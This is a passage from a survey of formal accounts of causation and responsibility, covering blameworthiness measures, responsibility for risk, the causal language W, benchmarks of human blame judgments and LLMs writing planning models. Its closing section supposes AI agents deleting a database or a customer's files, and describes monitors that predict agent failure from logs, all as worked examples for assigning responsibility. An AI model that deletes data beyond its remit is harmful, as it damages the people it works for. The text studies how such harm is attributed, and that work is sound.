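If two rifles are loaded, a rifleman has a one in five chance of holding one of them, and his degree of responsibility if he does is 1/2. His average responsibility is therefore again 1/10. His degree of blameworthiness drops to 0, because the prisoner would die even if he held his fire. Degree of blameworthiness is a but-for test with probabilities, and it has the same trouble with overdetermination. When all ten rifles are loaded, each man knows that he is firing a fatal shot, yet his degree of blameworthiness is 0. If each thought there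 was a small chance that all the others would refuse to fire, his blameworthiness would equal that chance.

### Knowing what caused what

These measures depend on what an agent believed before acting, whereas an investigator asks afterwards whether anyone knows what caused the harm. In 2021, Khan and Lespérance added knowledge of causes to the situation calculus account of causation. In their account, an agent knows that an event caused an outcome if the event is a cause of that outcome in every history the agent considers possible.

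Suppose a neighbour hears a bottle break and knows that Suzy and Billy each threw a rock, but not whose rock arrived first. Suzy's throw is the cause in some of the histories the neighbour considers possible, and Billy's is the cause in the rest. She therefore knows that one of the children broke the bottle, but not which one. If she then watches a recording, she can discard the histories that do not match it and learn the cause, even though nothing about the bottle has changed.

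Someone can also know that a harm is avoidable without knowing how to avoid it. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, give the example of a safe. Knowing that some password opens it doesn't help a person who doesn't know which one. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore hold a group responsible only if its members knew of a particular action that would have avoided the harm.

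### Risk without harm

Under standard definitions, such as that of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, a group is responsible only if the outcome occurred and the group knew a strategy that would have prevented it. Gladyshev and colleagues show that these definitions fail when every option carries some risk.

In their main example, a patient has a 60 per cent chance of dying without treatment. An adviser can prescribe treatment A, B or C, which lower the risk to 55, 30 and 10 per cent respectively. Suppose the adviser prescribes A and the patient dies. No option was certain to prevent the death, so under the definition the adviser had no preventive strategy and is not responsible. Nobody else made a choice, so nobody is responsible for a death that C would probably have prevented.

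The standard definition can also be too strict. In a second example, a self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001 per cent risk of an accident at its current speed. Speeding up raises the risk to 0.005 per cent, and stopping in a car park reduces it to zero. Under this definition, the car is responsible if it keeps its speed and has an accident, because it could have stopped, but not if it speeds up and nothing happens.

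Gladyshev and colleagues therefore treat the risk itself as the bad outcome. The law does something similar with endangerment offences, such as leaving a gun where a child can reach it. They compare three definitions, one of which comes from their earlier work:

- *Exceeding a threshold*: the risk is above a fixed limit, and the agent could have kept it within the limit.
- *Not choosing the safest option*: the agent could have made the risk lower than it is.
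- *Increasing the risk*: the risk is higher than before the agent acted, and the agent could have avoided raising it.

The table uses a limit of 20 per cent for the patient and 0.001 per cent for the car.

| Choice | Risk | Exceeds the limit | Not the safest | Increases the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment B | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment C | 10% | No | No | No |
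| Speed up | 0.005% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the same speed | 0.001% | No | Yes | No |
| Stop | 0% | No | No | No |

None of these verdicts depends on whether the patient dies or the car crashes. Two advisers who both prescribe A are equally responsible, even if one patient is lucky.

Requiring the safest option is reasonable for the adviser, but it would forbid driving altogether. Forbidding only increases in risk is reasonable for the car, but it clears an adviser who prescribes A, since 55 per cent is still less than 60. A fixed limit can give sensible answers in both cases, but Gladyshev and colleagues point out that the law rarely specifies one. They conclude that different settings need different definitions, and regard their logic, which can express all three, as their main contribution. A program can check any of these definitions against a model in polynomial time.

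Another weakness of the definition based on increases is that it compares the risk only with its level a moment earlier. If the car speeds up and then holds its new speed, only the speeding up raises the risk, so under this definition the car is not responsible for driving dangerously once its speed is steady. The logic can refer to earlier moments, so a modeller could compare the risk with its level at the start of the journey instead, but someone must then decide which moment is right.

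All three definitions give only a yes or a no, so they put treatments A and B in the same class. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula distinguishes them, and it does not require the harm to occur either. If the treatments are equally burdensome to the adviser, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.45 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The formula also gives a reason not to stop the car. Stopping delays the passengers and reduces the risk by only one in 100,000, so the blameworthiness of driving on at the same speed is close to zero.

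## Writing the model and running it on real cases

The definitions of cause and responsibility described so far all apply to a model that somebody has already written. To write one, a programmer reads a story and decides which fluents, events and preconditions to include. In the 2015 trolley program, a mistake at this stage put the train in two places at once. Even without mistakes, two models of the same story can yield different causes.

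### Separating the story from general knowledge

In *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality*, Gelfond, Fandinno and Balai (2023) designed a language called W that keeps the model close to the text of the story. They object that most formal versions of Suzy and Billy put "Suzy's rock gets there first" into the general rules, although it is a fact about one occasion, so the modeller has to write a new model if Billy's rock arrives first. They want what John McCarthy called *elaboration tolerance*, which means a small change to the story needs only a small change to its formal version.

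A model in W has two parts. The *background theory* contains general causal laws that other stories can reuse. One such law is that a bottle breaks at time I if someone began a throw that takes D steps at time I − D, the bottle was intact just before, and no exception applies. The *scenario* contains what is specific to the story, such as initial facts, deliberate actions, deliberate refusals to act, and observations. For Suzy and Billy, slightly simplified, it reads:

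```
init(not broken)
do(suzy_throws, t1)
do(billy_throws, t2)
t1 + duration(suzy_throws) < t2 + duration(billy_throws)
```

The times `t1` and `t2` are unknowns. The last line encodes "Suzy's rock gets there first" without specifying whether she threw earlier or her rock flew faster. If Billy's rock arrives first, the modeller only has to reverse the inequality. If the two sides are equal, both throws are causes.

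W can also work backwards from an observation, as investigators often have to. Suppose Suzy's throw takes two steps and Billy's takes four. If the bottle is intact at time 0 and broken at time 2, Suzy must have thrown at time 0. If the first report of the broken bottle comes at time 3, she threw at time 0 or 1.

In an earlier version, *Causal Analysis of Events Occurring in Trajectories of Dynamic Domains*, Gelfond and Balai aimed to pass what Judea Pearl calls the mini-Turing test, which involves encoding a simple story and checking whether the program answers causal questions about it as a person would. In their example, a firing squad shoots only after a court order. If the scenario contains an *observation* that one soldier shot, the program infers that the court ordered the execution and the other soldier shot too. If it instead contains a *decision* by that soldier to shoot on his own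 initiative, the program infers neither.

### One story, different causes

To find the cause of an outcome, W searches for proofs of it from the scenario and the causal laws. It discards any proof that uses all the causal laws of another proof plus others. Roughly, it then finds the earliest moment at which the deliberate actions so far guaranteed the outcome. The cause consists of the deliberate actions in the proof from that moment onwards.

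In the second benchmark story, an engineer flips a railway switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly when it would have anyway. The switch also has a neutral position, which would stop the train from getting through. One proof of the arrival relies on the switch having been out of neutral from the start, and another on the engineer having set it to the right. The second proof needs one more causal law, so W discards it. This leaves the train's approach as the only cause of its arrival, which is a sensible answer.

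The answer changes if the modeller describes the outcome in more detail. Suppose the train sets off at time 0, reaches the switch at time 3 and needs five steps on either track. If the outcome is "the train arrives at time 8", any proof that uses the published law for arrival times has to include the track that the train actually took. Every proof then includes the engineer's flip of the switch, so the approach and the flip together are the cause. Yet the train would still have arrived at time 8 if she had not flipped the switch.

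What the modeller records as an action can also change the list. In another of the test stories, a stronger girl orders Suzy and Billy to throw. The next table compares W with Sarmiento and colleagues' NESS definition on four descriptions of what Suzy did. It leaves out the rock's impact, an intermediate event.

| How the modeller describes it | Causes in W | Causes under the NESS definition |
|---|---|---|
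| Suzy throws | Her throw | Her throw |
| Suzy aims and then throws; without aiming, she would miss | Her throw | Her aiming and her throw |
| A girl orders Suzy to throw, and a general law makes Suzy obey | The order | The order and Suzy's throw |
| A girl orders Suzy to throw, and Suzy decides to do so | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |

All four could describe the same events. Gelfond and colleagues discuss the first three and accept the third result for W, reasoning that the throw is the immediate cause and the order is the deliberate one. But they also allow Suzy to refuse, in which case the order she was given has no effect. If the modeller records her obedience as a decision, the proof that starts from her decision uses fewer laws than the one that starts from the order, so the order drops off the list. In a model of soldiers who follow an unlawful command, one line in the scenario would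 therefore determine whether the commander or the soldier appears on the list.

W leaves out Suzy's aiming because nobody could have predicted the broken bottle when she aimed. The same reasoning gives a worse result when someone else does the preparation. If two killers each add half a lethal dose of poison, only the second is a cause of the death when they act one after the other, but both are causes when they act at the same moment.

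### The cost of comparing alternatives

Even a good model can require too much computation to run. Finding causes within one story requires only one trace, but Berreby and colleagues check whether an outcome was avoidable by comparing all the ways people could have chosen. Ten independent yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 30 have about a billion. Testing only causally linked pairs saves some work, but the program still has to build the simulations.

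The way the 2018 program numbers its simulations sets a much lower limit. To number a new simulation, the program multiplies the previous simulation's number by ten and adds the time of the newly reversed choice. This works for times 1 to 9, but a single reversal at time 12 gets the number 12, which also stands for reversals at times 1 and 2. The program would therefore treat the two as the same simulation.

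The program also builds nothing further from a simulation numbered above 99, so no simulation can reverse more than three choices. In a story with one independent choice at each time from 1 to 9, the program would cover only 130 of the 512 combinations. This can change a verdict, because the program reports that a choice was the only way to reach an outcome unless it finds a simulation that shows another way, and it will miss any that requires four or more reversals. A better numbering scheme would remove both limits, but not the exponential growth.

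Berreby and colleagues give no running times. For rival accounts, the proved complexity ranges from polynomial time for Gladyshev and colleagues' definitions of responsibility for risk to doubly exponential time for De Giacomo and colleagues' strategic definitions. An investigator could not use either result to predict how long a program would take on a particular accident.

### Testing against human judgments

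The evidence for these models consists mostly of thought experiments, proofs and small programs. Gelfond and colleagues try W on variants of a few well-known stories and compare the answers with intuition, leaving algorithms for computing causes to future work. Sarmiento and colleagues offer proofs that their program follows their definition, and Berreby and colleagues provide worked examples and downloadable code. In each case, the people who proposed the definition also chose the stories and wrote the models. Since the choice of model can change the answer, success on these stories is weak evidence that a definition will work on an unfamiliar case. A stronger test would be to give several programmers the same accident report and check whether their models yield the same causes.

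*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, provides a larger collection of human judgments, though it was built to test language models. It contains 7,639 questions in English and Chinese about how responsible or blameworthy a person is, with "no", "low", "medium" and "high" as the possible answers. Some of the stories follow scenarios from psychological research, and others are rewritten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

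In one story, a general orders a strike during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows but chooses that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The strike injures the workers. Under the 2018 rules, only the soldier's act causes the injuries, while the general and the platoon leader merely enable someone else's choice. To distinguish between those two, a program would need to represent what each knew.

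Two psychology experts answered the questions independently and agreed on 86.8 per cent of them. The benchmark keeps only the questions they agreed on, so it excludes many of the contested cases that courts have to settle. The researchers tested 32 language models with four styles of prompt. Grok-4.3 did best, matching the experts' exact answer 58 per cent of the time. Its rankings of the people within each story correlated with the experts' rankings at 0.627 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most models matched the exact level more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked people better for blame. Among the 23 open models, larger ones generally did better.

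The researchers also examined the internal activations of five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In three, a simple classifier could predict with nearly 90 per cent accuracy whether the person in the story acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. Shifting the activations towards "intentional" or "had a duty" made all five models' judgements of the person harsher, as psychological theory predicts. Whether the person could have prevented the harm had the least consistent influence. The strategic definitions provide a way to calculate this, so a logical model might be most useful there.

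### Language models that write the model

To run a causal program on thousands of such stories, someone would have to write a model of each one. Several groups have tested whether language models can do this kind of work. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 language models descriptions of 101 small worlds and asked them to write the preconditions and effects of each action in the planning language PDDL. The descriptions deliberately left out the preconditions and effects, so the models had to infer them from common sense.

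The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score below 60 per cent on both preconditions and effects without a chance to correct its errors. F1 is lowered by both missing and wrong items. Most errors were missing preconditions or effects, and a causal chain depends on both. In a preliminary test, a language model and human annotators hardly agreed on which action descriptions contained errors.

*LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025) added a way to find such errors. A language model writes a program in an action language called BC+, along with small test questions and expected answers. For a river-crossing puzzle, one test might check that an overloaded boat cannot cross. A separate reasoning program runs the tests, and the language model revises its work if the results look wrong. On 30 puzzles, this raised the number of runnable programs from 7 to 26 and the number that gave correct answers from 5 to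 15. People could fix most of the others with two or three corrections on average.

BC+ would also have prevented the mistake in the trolley program. It can represent a train's location as a single fluent with many possible values, so the train can be in only one place at a time.

These two tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have overtaken. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), language models wrote answer set programs for logic puzzles and similar problems in late 2025. They could revise each program up to ten times but needed only 2.18 rounds on average. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) covers only the translation of goals, which is easier than writing a causal model because a goal contains no preconditions or effects. It also deals with a kind of planning in which nothing happens unless an agent acts, which rules out a train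 that rolls on by itself.

Another advantage of puzzles is that one can check the solutions. *ASP-Bench* (2026) accepts any program whose solutions satisfy the problem, however the program is written. This is fairer than comparing programs with a reference text, which had rejected three out of four correct programs because their code was different. But a causal model needs more than correct solutions. In the pollution story, two equivalent ways of writing the discharge condition produce the same events, so a test of this kind would accept both, even though they give different NESS-causes. Someone still has to check whether each condition belongs in the model.

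### Records kept by AI agents

For AI agents that use software tools, part of the model could come from their own logs. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose in a paper from May 2026 that such systems keep records from which one can compute responsibility. The parties would include the developers of the agent and its tools, the platform operator and the user. Each party's causal contribution is the difference that its decisions made to the probability of harm:

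```
contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened)
               - Pr(harm, without this party's decisions)
```

A party is responsible only if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen the harm. Its share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution. Any share the parties do not account for goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring. A table called the *responsibility tensor* divides each share among dimensions such as law, professional practice and ethics, using weights that people must agree on for each use.

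The proposal covers four stages:

- In design, developers document how the components depend on each other.
- In engineering, they log each step and estimate risk while the agent is running.
- In deployment, people decide who should have foreseen what.
- In use, monitors look for harms that build up slowly over many interactions.

Like the degree of blameworthiness, this measure fails in cases of overdetermination. If two agents send the same command to delete a database at the same moment, removing either one changes nothing, so both contributions are zero and institutions bear all the responsibility. The Shapley shares of Baier and colleagues would give each agent half. The rule for shares is also incomplete. If two parties contribute 0.6 and 0.2 to a foreseeable harm, their shares must be in the ratio 3 to 1, but the rule does not determine how much is left for institutions.

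Hu and colleagues tested the engineering stage on logs from four benchmarks for AI agents, including web navigation and customer service. They trained monitors to predict from the steps so far whether an agent was about to fail its task, and all the monitors did much better than chance. One version sorts the steps into a few states that people can inspect. In web navigation, a badly chosen search query had a risk score of 0.51, a switch to an outside search engine 0.43, and entering login details only 0.10.

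The trial does not compute any party's causal contribution. A monitor can detect that a bad search query often comes before a failure without showing that the query caused it, and a failed task does not necessarily harm anyone. The researchers relied on their own interpretation of the log to attribute the bad query to the search tool's developer and the outside search to the platform operator.

In W's terms, the log supplies the scenario, which is the record of which actions occurred and when, but not the background theory, which specifies what each action requires and changes. If one agent gives another access to a customer's files and the second agent deletes them, the log can record both actions. To conclude that granting access made the deletion possible, a program also needs the rule that deleting files requires access.
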